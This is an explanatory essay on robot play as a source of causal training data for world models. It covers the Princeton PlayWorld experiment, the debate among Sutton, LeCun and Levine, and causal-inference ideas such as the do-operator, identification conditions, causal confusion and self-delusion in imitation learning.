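# Robot exploration and play as a way of learning how the world works

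## What robot play is and the argument for it

Robot play is a way of gathering training data in which a robot handles objects with no human operator and no single task to complete. Cameras and joint sensors record what the robot did and what happened next, and engineers train a neural network on the recordings. Some researchers think a robot can learn from play how objects respond when it pushes or grips them, and doubt that it could learn the same from internet text and video.

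In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) left a robot arm at Princeton University running for up to eight hours at a time, sometimes overnight, at a table with a square of tape on it. The square held a bowl, a carrot and a plush polar bear in some sessions, and a towel or a pair of blocks in others. At the start of each episode, one program used the camera image to write a short instruction, such as "Put the carrot in the white bowl" or "Drag the blue towel across the table", and another program moved the arm. The team varied the wording on purpose, because an unfamiliar verb or noun makes the arm behave differently. The dataset included failures, such as the gripper closing on air or an object slipping out of it, as well as successes. When an object ended up outside the tape, the next instruction was to move it back towards the middle. The team recorded 30 hours of this play on the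 real arm.

### The terms

The program that moves the arm is a *policy*, a rule or trained network that turns what the robot senses into its next action. This policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The program that writes the instructions is a *vision-language model* (VLM). It takes images and text and outputs only text, so it can suggest folding the towel but can't move the arm to do it.

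Robots more often learn from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, usually successfully. This kind of steering, in which the person supplies the motor commands, is called *teleoperation*. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, say that teleoperation limits how many new skills a robot can acquire and how fast and agile those skills are.

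Yin and colleagues wanted their recordings for a *world model*, a trained model that predicts what the robot will observe next, given what it has observed and the action it takes. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun boils the idea down to "state, action, next state". Written out, the model learns the probability

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

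where $x_t$ stands for the camera images and the arm's own position at time $t$, and $a_t$ for the action at that time. The actions make the difference. Without them the formula describes a model that predicts how a scene will unfold, and LeCun calls such a model unconditional. With them, a robot can plan: it compares several sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one that ends nearest the goal.

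*Exploration* means choosing actions for what they will reveal, even if that means less immediate success. A program can explore a video game or a simulator. *Play* is exploration among objects without one fixed task, though a playing robot may have many small tasks. The Princeton arm, for example, got a new instruction every episode. *Tether* (2026), by William Liang and colleagues, describes play made up of six chores, including moving a pineapple from table to shelf and moving it back. Finishing either of these two chores sets up the other. A *reset* returns the robot and its objects to a state from which practice can continue, so pairing chores this way provides resets as part of the play.

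Roboticists also use the term "play data" when a person controls the robot. To collect this *human play data*, an operator steers the robot freely among objects with no set task. Yin and colleagues collected some for comparison. Each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time, and the robot tries only what the operator thinks of. *Autonomous play*, the kind in the overnight scene, has no operator. According to Yin and colleagues, earlier robotics work on play typically relied on people either to do the playing or to supervise the robot, so good results from that work may not apply to a robot left alone.

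"Self-play" is even easier to misread. Dupoux and colleagues use it for solitary activity in which the learner acts, the results train its world model, and the model's prediction errors reward it for trying things it cannot yet predict. In most of AI, the term means that a program competes against copies of itself. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use it in this competitive sense when they list board games that programs have mastered, including backgammon, chess and Go. Their main example is AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play.

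AlphaZero's success does not prove that a robot could learn the same way by playing with a bowl and a carrot. A chess program has exact rules, a definite winner, and an opponent that improves as fast as it does. It can also play games as quickly as its computers allow, whereas a robot arm has to wait for the carrot to stop rolling. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents of this kind did not progress from simulation to open-ended reality.

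The idea of robot play is older than the models that now make it practical. Psychologists had long described how infants learn to control their bodies through apparently aimless movement, which roboticists call motor babbling. Vocal babbling is similar. Dupoux and colleagues note that infants' first sounds do not resemble the speech around them, and that children with hearing loss make them too. In 1990 and 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed neural networks that build a model of their surroundings and get their reward from curiosity. Developmental robotics, a field that draws on child psychology, tried such ideas on machines. In 2005, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues published "The playground experiment", about a robot they called curious. By 2016, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta were teaching real robots to grasp from 50,000 tries over 700 hours. A decade later, the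 Princeton team was able to add two pretrained models, one that could propose something to do with a towel and another that could more or less do it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for play comes down to this:

1. Acting yields causal information. A robot that chooses its actions and records the results learns what its actions do.
2. *Passive data*, meaning text, images or video recorded without the learner choosing any of the actions, does not supply enough of that information.
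3. Play is cheap.
4. Play can reach the events that matter, such as the slips and collisions that decide whether a task succeeds.
5. Play can be made safe enough.

Therefore play is a route to a model of how the world works.

*Understanding the World Through Action*, by the roboticist Sergey Levine (2021), comes closest to stating the whole idea of robot play. Levine imagines a robot that does the jobs its user sets and, in its "spare time", generates possible goals and practises reaching them. Each session deepens its understanding of "the causal structure in the world". He admits that a commercial robot playing in this way may seem far-fetched.

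The argument for robot play starts with causal information. A learner that only watches can see which events go together but struggles to tell correlation from causation, which Dupoux and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of learning by observation. A learner that changes something itself (an *intervention*, in the language of causal inference) can see what follows from its action. Demonstrations record actions but have a related weakness. A skilled operator nearly always picks up the carrot, so a model trained on skilled operators has seen little besides the gripper closing and the carrot rising. If the gripper then closes a centimetre short, the model may well predict that the carrot will rise anyway. Yin and colleagues found that this kind of "hallucinated success" was the most common error among their models trained on human-collected data. Part of the problem is *coverage*,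 the range of situations and actions in a dataset, and more varied demonstrations might fix some of it.

Passive data falls short more in some cases than in others. LeCun points to astronomy as a difficult case for the argument that it falls short, because astronomers predict the paths of planets very well without being able to move them. Internet video usually lacks any record of the commands that produced the movement on screen. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes recordings with labelled actions as particularly scarce in real-world settings, but it also covers methods that infer the missing actions from the video. If those methods improve, robots will need to learn less through play.

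Calling robot play "cheap" mainly means that it takes little human effort, which Levine regards as the bottleneck on how much data a learning system can have. An arm can run through the night with very little human help. Still, Dupoux and colleagues call learning by action "notoriously sample-inefficient", since even simple tasks can take a large number of tries. A robot may therefore need many hours of play to learn something useful, even if each hour takes almost no human effort.

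Reaching the right events therefore matters as much as running for a long time. The Princeton arm's makers say that most of what it recorded was near-repetition and that interesting contacts were rare. On the podcast *Automated*, Levine said a robot should be getting experience just beyond what it can already do, which he called the "zone of proximal development", a term from child psychology. A robot left to itself needs some way of finding that zone.

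For safety, Yin and colleagues capped the movement of each joint and kept the arm inside a conservative workspace. This worked for a bowl and a plush toy on a laboratory table. A commenter on Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) raised the harder case, asking how robots could train in the real world without destroying themselves. The commenter noted that infants also flail about, but they have soft bodies, weak muscles and attentive parents.

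The consequences for the argument depend on which premise is false. If robots can learn enough about cause and effect from video, they don't need play, even if it is cheap and safe. Robots could still learn from play that was expensive or somewhat dangerous, but people would have to decide where it was worth the money.

### Play instead of the internet, or on top of it

The argument has a strong version, that learning by acting should replace training on internet-scale data, and a weak version, that it should supplement that training.

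Richard Sutton comes closest to holding the strong version. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he denied that large language models have a world model at all, arguing that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put the weak version to him, suggesting that imitating people gives a system a sensible starting point, on which it can then build from experience. Sutton disagreed. He said that prior knowledge has to be knowledge *of* something, and that a language model has no goal and therefore no standard by which anything it says is right. He also argued that, historically, researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it and lose to methods that scale. Infants, he said, wave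 their hands about and see what happens, without being given examples of the correct movement. He had made the same point in a talk that June, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), with a video of a baby crawling around and examining toys.

Patel had a good counterexample. Systems built on language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so adding experience to imitation evidently works in at least one field. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. His reply weakens his case for mathematics but not for robots, which act in the physical world.

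Sutton fits the strong side imperfectly, because he argues for experience with a goal and a robot at play has no fixed one. He does allow that a learner can check its world model without any reward, by comparing its predictions with what happens, and this part of his view fits play. He has also softened his position. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a later Sequoia Capital interview with him and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice they have been enemies. He expects that people will eventually copy a new robot's knowledge from an older robot instead of retraining it from the internet. He still called synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator people could write.

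Sutton's essay with David Silver is milder than his interviews. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data", which is a claim about the relative amounts of each. One of their main examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs produced by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. They add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites. Most of the agents they imagine are health assistants, tutors and the like. They mention a robotic arm only in passing, as equipment for an agent that runs laboratory experiments.

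LeCun supports the weak version of the argument, though he is sometimes taken for an ally of the strong one because he is equally scornful of language models. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, he said that animals learn how the world works through observation and "an incomprehensibly small amount of interactions". On this view, most of the learning comes from watching. Dupoux, LeCun and colleagues propose a design in which learning from observation and learning from action support each other. Observation supplies compact representations and predictions that make trial and error more practical, and acting provides data that observation lacks. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) gives a small example of this division of labour. On a set of simulated control tasks, a world model trained on a mixture of recordings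 with and without action labels performed strongly with about a tenth of the labelled data that conventional models used.

Levine also holds a weak version of the argument. Readers of *Sporks of AGI* took its point to be that substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation or videos of people, can supplement that data but not replace it. Levine said that quite a few readers called this obvious, but that about half of them meant it was obviously wrong. Real robot data can also come from teleoperated robots and robots at work, not only from play. In another of Patel's interviews, Levine looked forward to a "flywheel", in which robots good enough to be useful collect experience on the job and improve from it. His 2021 paper had already allowed for a robot that spends all its time on assigned work and "plays" only in memory, by learning from its old recordings how to reach outcomes that nobody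 had asked for.

The Princeton arm is an example of the weak version. Before Yin and colleagues trained their world model on play, it had already been trained twice on other people's data, first as a general video generator and then on a large collection of robot demonstrations. The models that generated the tasks and controlled the arm had also learned from human-made data. Better predictions from this system are therefore evidence for adding play to data from the internet and human operators. Testing the strong version would require a robot that started with neither kind of data.

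## Why data from one's own actions carries causal information

Adding play to demonstrations and internet video makes sense only if play contains information they lack. According to the argument's first premise, play adds information about what the robot's own actions cause. Whether a recording contains this information depends more on how the actor chose the actions than on how long the recording is.

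### Seeing and doing

Suppose an office has 1,000 drawers, half of them locked. The staff know which ones are locked, so they pull 475 of the unlocked drawers, which open, and only 25 of the locked ones, which don't. A camera records these 500 pulls, 95% of which succeed. A robot that can't tell the drawers apart and pulls at random succeeds half the time.

Both numbers are correct. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation to distinguish them, which he summarises in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). $P(\text{open} \mid \text{pull})$ is the probability that a drawer opens given that we see someone pull it, here 0.95. $P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{pull}))$ is the probability that it opens if we make the pull happen, here 0.5. The *do-operator*, written $do(\cdot)$, stands for an intervention. It replaces whatever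 normally decides the variable (here, the staff and their knowledge of the locks) with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

With $L$ for the state of the lock, the two calculations are:

$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{pull}) = \sum_{L} P(\text{open} \mid \text{pull}, L)\,P(L \mid \text{pull}) = 1 \times 0.95 + 0 \times 0.05 = 0.95$$

$$P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{pull})) = \sum_{L} P(\text{open} \mid \text{pull}, L)\,P(L) = 1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

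If a staff member pulls a drawer, that is evidence that the drawer is unlocked, but a random pull by the robot is not. The lock is a *confounder* because it affects both whether staff pull a drawer and whether it opens.

Another year of video would make the 95% estimate more precise but no closer to 50%. Pearl writes that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observations alone, "regardless of how big the data". He says a child learns them through "playful manipulation of the environment".

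If every locked drawer had a red dot, an analyst could split the filmed pulls by dot, apply the second formula and get 50% without touching a drawer. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) note in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have studied extensively when such calculations work. But the analyst has to assume that nothing else affects both the pulling and the opening, and Lattimore and Ong (2018) point out in *A Primer on Causal Analysis* that no test on observational data can rule out such a hidden confounder.

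In the office example, the video only makes pulling look more effective than it is. Confounding can also make the worse of two actions look better. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) describe an imaginary clinic whose doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. The oldest patients never recover on either treatment. With one choice of the example's free parameter, 37.5% of patients given the second treatment recover in the clinic's records, and none given the first do. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone got the first treatment, compared with 30% if everyone got the second.

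A video model that is not given the action produces yet another number. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that such a model averages over the behaviour in its data. In the office, 47.5% of all drawers end up open, so the model would predict that figure for a typical drawer. If the staff went on holiday, the true figure would fall to zero, although the drawers would work as before.

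### When a robot's log identifies an effect

A log *identifies* the effect of an action if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would settle on a single answer, and the right one. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, worked out when this is true for an agent learning from its own experience. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, did the same for robots that handle objects. Their results come down to two conditions:

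1. The robot chose its actions at random, or else the log contains everything the policy used to choose them.
2. The robot tried every relevant action in every relevant situation.

In symbols:

$$S_{t+1}(a) \perp A_t \mid H_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(a \mid h) > 0$$

Here $H_t$ is the recorded history up to time $t$, $A_t$ is the action the robot took, and $S_{t+1}(a)$ is the state that would follow if the action were $a$. The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$ after history $h$. When both conditions hold,

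$$P(\text{next state} \mid \text{history}, \text{action}) = P(\text{next state} \mid \text{history}, do(\text{action})).$$

Ordinary training of a world model fits the left-hand side, so under these conditions it also learns the right-hand side, with no special causal method.

The proof follows the drawer calculation. A hidden factor, such as the lock, may affect the outcome. For the outcomes observed after an action to show what the action causes, the action must carry no information about that factor beyond what the history already contains. A pull by a member of staff is evidence that the drawer is unlocked, but a pull that depends only on a coin toss, or on camera images already in the log, adds no information about the lock beyond what the log contains.

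Gasse and colleagues give an example in which the first condition can hold without the second. A light beside a door is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person wants to know which button to press. If they watch another colour-blind person, they will see A work 60% of the time and B 40%, and can safely choose A. If they watch someone who sees the light and always presses correctly, both buttons will appear to work every time. If that person announced the colour before each press, the log would contain the confounder, but the viewer would still never see the wrong button pressed under either colour, so the second condition would fail. To estimate both buttons' effects from the announcements, the viewer would need to watch someone who sometimes presses the wrong button.

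Yang and colleagues also assume that the action in the log is the one that took place, which can fail on real hardware. Suppose a robot picks drawers at random, but its fingers slip more often off stiff ones. If the engineers keep only the trials in which the grip held, loose drawers will be overrepresented, and pulling will look easier than it is. Lattimore and Ong describe the equivalent problem in medical trials, where some patients don't take the drug they were assigned. Researchers can still measure the effect of prescribing the drug. Likewise, engineers can still use a robot's log to identify the effect of the *command* to pull, provided that they keep the trials in which the fingers slipped.

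A robot has a record of its commands, while methods that infer missing actions from video have to reconstruct them from changes between frames. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) explains that the usual training objective allows the inferred "action" to include anything that helps predict the next frame, including a moving background or camera. A robot can't issue an action that includes such motion, because part of it was never under anyone's control.

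### Most robot play is not a randomised experiment

The Princeton arm chose which object to reach for, and from which side, based on what its camera saw rather than at random. Anyone who treats its log as a randomised trial and compares the average results of different movements will confuse the effects of the movements with the effects of the scenes that prompted them.

The log can still meet the first condition in the other way. Neither of the arm's two programs had a private source of information about the carrot. If the recordings contain the images and instructions the programs used, and any randomness in their outputs came from a random number generator, then nothing unrecorded affected both the choice of action and its result. In that case, comparisons between actions taken in the same recorded situation are causal.

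Engineers can lose this causal information without noticing. A policy may use two cameras while the world model trains on only one, or it may respond to something that happened ten seconds ago while the world model receives only the last two seconds. In either case, the policy has information that the world model lacks. A supervisor who stops a robot arm whenever a bowl looks about to tip causes a similar problem, because the log will contain too few tipped bowls.

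The second condition is harder to meet. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) points out that no dataset can cover every action when actions are continuous, and that overlap is also difficult to achieve when a situation has many features. A robot never pulls the same drawer twice from exactly the same angle, so its model has to assume that similar pulls in similar situations have similar results. That assumption is reasonable while an arm moves through empty air, but it often fails around contact, where a tiny difference in grip can decide whether an object moves.

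A clever exploration rule doesn't always produce good evidence about every action. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) requires every action to keep some minimum probability. This excludes UCB and Thompson sampling, two popular rules for choosing what to try, unless the designer forces some extra exploration. Both rules favour promising actions and can almost stop trying the rest, so a robot that uses them may end up with excellent evidence about a few actions and very little about the others.

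Where the conditions do hold, the log determines the *average* effects of actions. Yang and colleagues show that it does not determine what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. Say a robot has two ways of gripping a cup, and each works half the time on cups that look alike. Both grips may work on the same cups, so that switching from one to the other never hurts. Or each may work only on the cups where the other fails, so that switching turns a success into a failure half the time. The log could look the same either way. This makes no difference when choosing the grip with the better average, but it matters when asking whether the other grip would have saved a cup that broke.

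A log of a robot's play is weaker causal evidence than a randomised experiment with full coverage, but much stronger than video of people acting for unrecorded reasons. It supports causal predictions about the actions the robot tried, in the kinds of situations where it tried them.

### Two ways to go wrong with other people's actions

Many robots learn by imitating demonstrations, which include the expert's actions. A network receives what the expert saw and learns to predict what the expert did, but it may base its predictions on something that did not cause the expert's action.

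*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees the road with the dashboard covered. The second network drives better, even though it has less information, because the dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can predict braking very well from the light alone, but when it drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out.

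To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave simulated agents an extra input showing the expert's previous action. The tasks included driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged figure hop, and playing Atari games such as Pong. With the extra input, imitators needed many more demonstrations or failed outright. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the one without it, but played worse. They also reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which show the same pattern. A policy with access to the car's past positions was better than one without at predicting demonstrations it had not been trained on, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

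Acting can reveal this error, but a test on recordings can't, because in the recordings the light and the braking always go together. De Haan and colleagues trained a network to imitate the expert under many guesses about which inputs mattered, then ran the resulting policies and kept the guess that earned the most reward. This found the true causes within tens of episodes on the hill and hopping tasks. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues identified the causes more easily in two simulated control problems by varying the state in which each run starts. Other methods need only recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), for example, deals with one common case, in which the imitator learns to repeat its previous action.

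The problem persists in larger models. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes vision-language-action models that respond to the viewpoint or background instead of the task. The paper's training method often eliminates these shortcuts in simulation and on real robots. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes how familiar layouts and prominent objects override the written instruction.

This affects play too, because the arm's policy usually comes from demonstrations. If the policy reaches for the carrot for a bad reason, that doesn't harm a world model trained on the play log, as long as the log records what prompted the reach. But it can reduce coverage. If a familiar layout sends the arm to the carrot regardless of the instruction, varied instructions won't produce varied actions.

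The other failure, *self-delusion*, can happen even when a model has learned the expert's behaviour perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and results correctly learns that the expert chooses each box half the time and that the box the expert chooses always contains the prize.

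When the model itself picks box 1 at random, it treats the choice as though the expert had made it, and so predicts the prize with certainty. The correct prediction is $P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1}))$, which is 50% because the model's own choice contains no information about where the prize is. Similarly, a model trained on the office video will predict a 95% chance of success whenever the robot reaches for a drawer handle. This may be one source of the false successes that world models predict.

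Repeated choices can compound the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their imaginary expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. When the imitator counted its own past choices as evidence, it mostly chose a bad machine in two of three runs. It ended up favouring the best machine in all three when it treated those choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts.

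Self-delusion disappears if the learner can see whatever the expert knew, so a robot with a good view of the table will often avoid it. If the learner can't see what the expert knew, more demonstrations won't help. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and results. The learner then needs assumptions about what the expert knew, an expert who can say what they would have done in the learner's place, or experience of its own.

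Adding some of the robot's own experience to the data is not enough if the learner can't tell it from the rest. If 900 filmed pulls from the office are combined with 100 random pulls by the robot, the overall success rate is 90.5%, still far from the robot's true chances. Gasse and colleagues label each recording by who chose the actions, then fit a single model in which a hidden variable may influence the observed person's choices but not the learner's. They tested this only on small synthetic problems. Still, the labels take almost no effort to record, and anyone adding play to a large collection of demonstrations has a reason to keep them.

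### Hard cases

**Hidden mass and friction.** Suppose two identical cartons stand on a table, one full and one empty, and the robot can't see the difference. Yang and colleagues show that this hidden mass doesn't by itself confound the robot's log the way the lock confounded the video. Hidden physics makes the result of a push uncertain, but it biases the estimate only if unrecorded information about it reaches the policy. A robot that pushes without any clue to the weight learns the correct average over full and empty cartons. If it nudges a carton first, the nudge becomes part of the recorded history and can make the prediction for the next push more precise. The estimate becomes biased if the policy uses a force sensor that nobody logs and lifts only the cartons that feel light.

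**Slow effects.** An episode may end before the effect of an action appears. If a robot leaves milk on the counter and its log stops after a minute, the log won't include the milk spoiling. Longer records help, but they include many other actions between the cause and the effect. Gasse and colleagues' conditions apply at every step, so the robot needs experience of whole sequences. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences, and a robot choosing at random will follow any particular one about 0.1% of the time.

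Delays also make it harder to work out what caused what. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) compares two tiny simulated systems. In one, a first event triggers a second, which triggers a third. In the other, the first event triggers both of the others, but the third arrives later. For some settings, someone who only watches the events can't tell the systems apart, but someone who can trigger the second event alone can do so by waiting to see whether the third follows. Lansdell's agents that could trigger events themselves learned to tell the systems apart after a few thousand practice trials.

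Robots can't set each variable directly, as some simulated agents can. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that faced networks of five variables, one of them hidden, and could set any of the four visible ones to a chosen value. Working out such a network generally takes at least four interventions, one on each visible variable, even without noise. Lansdell points out that a robot's commands aren't of the form "set this variable". They move its joints. To change a block's position, the robot must push the block, and the push may also drag the towel underneath. The robot can then learn the effect of the push from its log, but not how much of that effect was due to the block and how much to the towel.

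A robot can't manipulate some causes at all. An outdoor robot can learn how braking works in the rain, because it chooses when to brake and can record the rain, but it can't make it rain. If rain always comes with poor light, the robot's own actions may never reveal whether crashes increase because the ground is wet or because its images are dim. A robot can influence people's minds only indirectly. It can change what a person hears or sees, by saying something or hiding a cup, and observe the response, but it can't directly set what that person believes or wants.

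Statisticians have long argued about whether causes that no one can manipulate have well-defined effects. *Non-Manipulable Causes* (2026) summarises the dispute. In the tradition of Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, there is "no causation without manipulation". Pearl replies that the do-operator gives these effects a precise meaning whether or not anyone can carry out the intervention. Even if Pearl is right, a robot can't get data on the weather's effects by changing the weather. Much like an astronomer, it has to rely on observation and assumptions.

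A robot can identify the effects of its own commands from its log, and those effects are most of what it needs to know to plan its movements. A model of how the world works would also have to include causes that its commands can't affect, so data from the robot's own actions can support only part of such a model.

**Actions that never vary.** A factory arm may close the same drawer in the same way a million times. Its log satisfies the first condition, because no hidden information influences the arm's actions, but it doesn't show what would happen if the arm closed the drawer differently. In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) constructs a set of environments with two possible actions and proves that unlimited demonstrations still leave every learner at risk of choosing badly, while one informative intervention can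 be enough to choose correctly. For example, if a demonstrator only ever presses the left button, the recordings are identical whether the right button is better or worse. Pressing the right button once would show which is better.

A neural network will still output a prediction for the action nobody tried, and the output may not show that this is a guess. The obvious remedy is to vary the actions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) proposes adding random disturbances of varying strength to an expert's actions while recording the demonstrations, so that the data separates true causes from coincidences. The size of the disturbances matters, because shifting the factory arm's grip by a few millimetres would show how it copes with a slightly misplaced grasp, but not what happens if it slams the drawer.

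## How much passive training can teach about cause and effect

No amount of video from the office would correct the 95% success rate, but one sentence of text might. Suppose a locksmith left a note: "Tried all 1,000 drawers today, 500 opened." Anyone who reads it learns that pulling opens half the drawers, without touching a handle. The note is passive data, but it records an intervention, so the second premise of the argument for play is false if it means that passive data *never* contains causal information. Whether the internet contains enough causal information depends on how many such notes it has and whether a network can do more than repeat them.

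### The sceptics and the reply

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his argument that a system trained only on observed data stays at the first level, however sophisticated its training objective. The paper also quotes Moritz Willig and colleagues, who think that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". On this view, a model can correctly answer that ice melts in a warm room because people have written that down, but it would fail on questions about a mechanism nobody has described.

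Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data can include the results of experiments. The results of a clinical trial are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. The internet has many scientific articles, and many posts by programmers who change one line, run the program again and explain why it stopped crashing. A model trained on these texts gets the action, the result and often the reason.

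The reply works better for text than for video, because a clip of a hand opening a drawer rarely shows why the person chose that drawer. But text rarely includes details such as how hard someone squeezed a carrot.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn to run experiments by imitating someone else's. They did all of this in simulation.

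The simplest task has five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them change every episode. In one episode, raising A might raise C, which lowers E. The agent first gets five steps to experiment. At each step it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees the values of all five before and after. Then it receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and has to choose the intervention that best achieves it.

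An expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the causal links between them, and then took the best action. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the expert's actions from recordings. It took no actions itself during training.

In the recordings, D never influenced E, directly or through other variables, although a shared cause could still make the two correlated. At test, D was on the main causal route to E, and the best variable to set was sometimes D and sometimes one further back. Each variable had its own inputs and actions, so nothing in the network's design made it treat D like the others.

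The network still earned close to the maximum reward. The researchers checked whether any of four simpler rules could explain this: repeating the action that had given E its highest value, picking the variable that had changed E the most, or following one of two rules based on correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these rules.

The network did worse on new patterns of links when the researchers cut the number of patterns in its training recordings from 1,277 to 428, and it did poorly with 195. Changing the form of the effects did less harm. After training on straight-line relationships, the network reached over 75% of the best possible reward on curved ones. In another version, with ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered, it learned to experiment only on the marked ones, including in combinations absent from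 training.

The network still has to intervene at test time because the links are new in every episode, so the recordings can't contain them. It learned a procedure for finding links, and that procedure needs new experimental results. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by removing the experiments from both training and testing, which made performance fall sharply. Letting the network watch the variables change by themselves was better than nothing, but much worse than letting it intervene.

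The imitator avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described because this expert had no private information. The expert learned the links from experiments that are in the recording, and the imitator can repeat those experiments.

A second set of tasks put the agent in a simulated room with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent was rewarded for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature mattered. For the first three trials it had a "magic wand" that could change an object's features, so it could make one object unique, pick it up and see whether it got a reward. On the last trial it had no wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature.

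During training, the network also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that the correct feature was shape and this object was the only square one. Networks trained with these explanations learned the task much more effectively than those trained without them.

Explanations also helped networks learn what they could not have learned from the recordings alone. In one dataset, the rewarded object was always unique in all three of colour, shape and texture, so no number of examples could show which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. But a wrong explanation would presumably have influenced the networks just as much as a right one, which is a problem for learning about causes from the internet.

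Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four complete example games. The rewarded feature in these games was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape, while in the test game it was a third feature. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature when the examples included both explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included neither. Either one alone helped, but the results were more reliable with both.

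The setup gave Chinchilla some help. It picked its moves from a list, and the researchers used whichever of ten candidate prompts worked best on games with the two familiar features. The expert in the examples also had to test the features in a fixed order. But Chinchilla dates from 2022 and is weak by current standards. Its success is hard to reconcile with the view that a passively trained model can only repeat causal facts.

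The experiments are weaker evidence that passive training would be enough for robots. The learner in the five-variable experiment had recordings of an expert who tried everything, and at test it could set any variable directly. A robot learning from video would mostly see people trying to get something done, and it can change things only by moving its joints. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems with some active training will generally learn more robust causal strategies than purely passive ones.

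### What capable agents must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do.

A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment may know about the treatment but be unable to experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this. In the paper, a change to the environment is an intervention on one of its variables, such as fixing its value or adding noise, and the agent knows which change has happened. If the agent makes the best decision under every such change, and under every random mixture of changes, then its decisions are enough to work out the full causal graph of everything that affects its score,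 including the probabilities.

The proof works by varying the proportions of a mixture until the agent's best decision changes. The proportions at which it changes depend on the environment's probabilities, so finding enough of these points reveals all of those probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered graph is approximate and may lack weak links.

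The theorem doesn't apply directly to a robot arm. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its score, which may be true when an agent makes a diagnosis but isn't when a robot pushes an object. Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this assumption. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with *every* local change, which is a severe demand.

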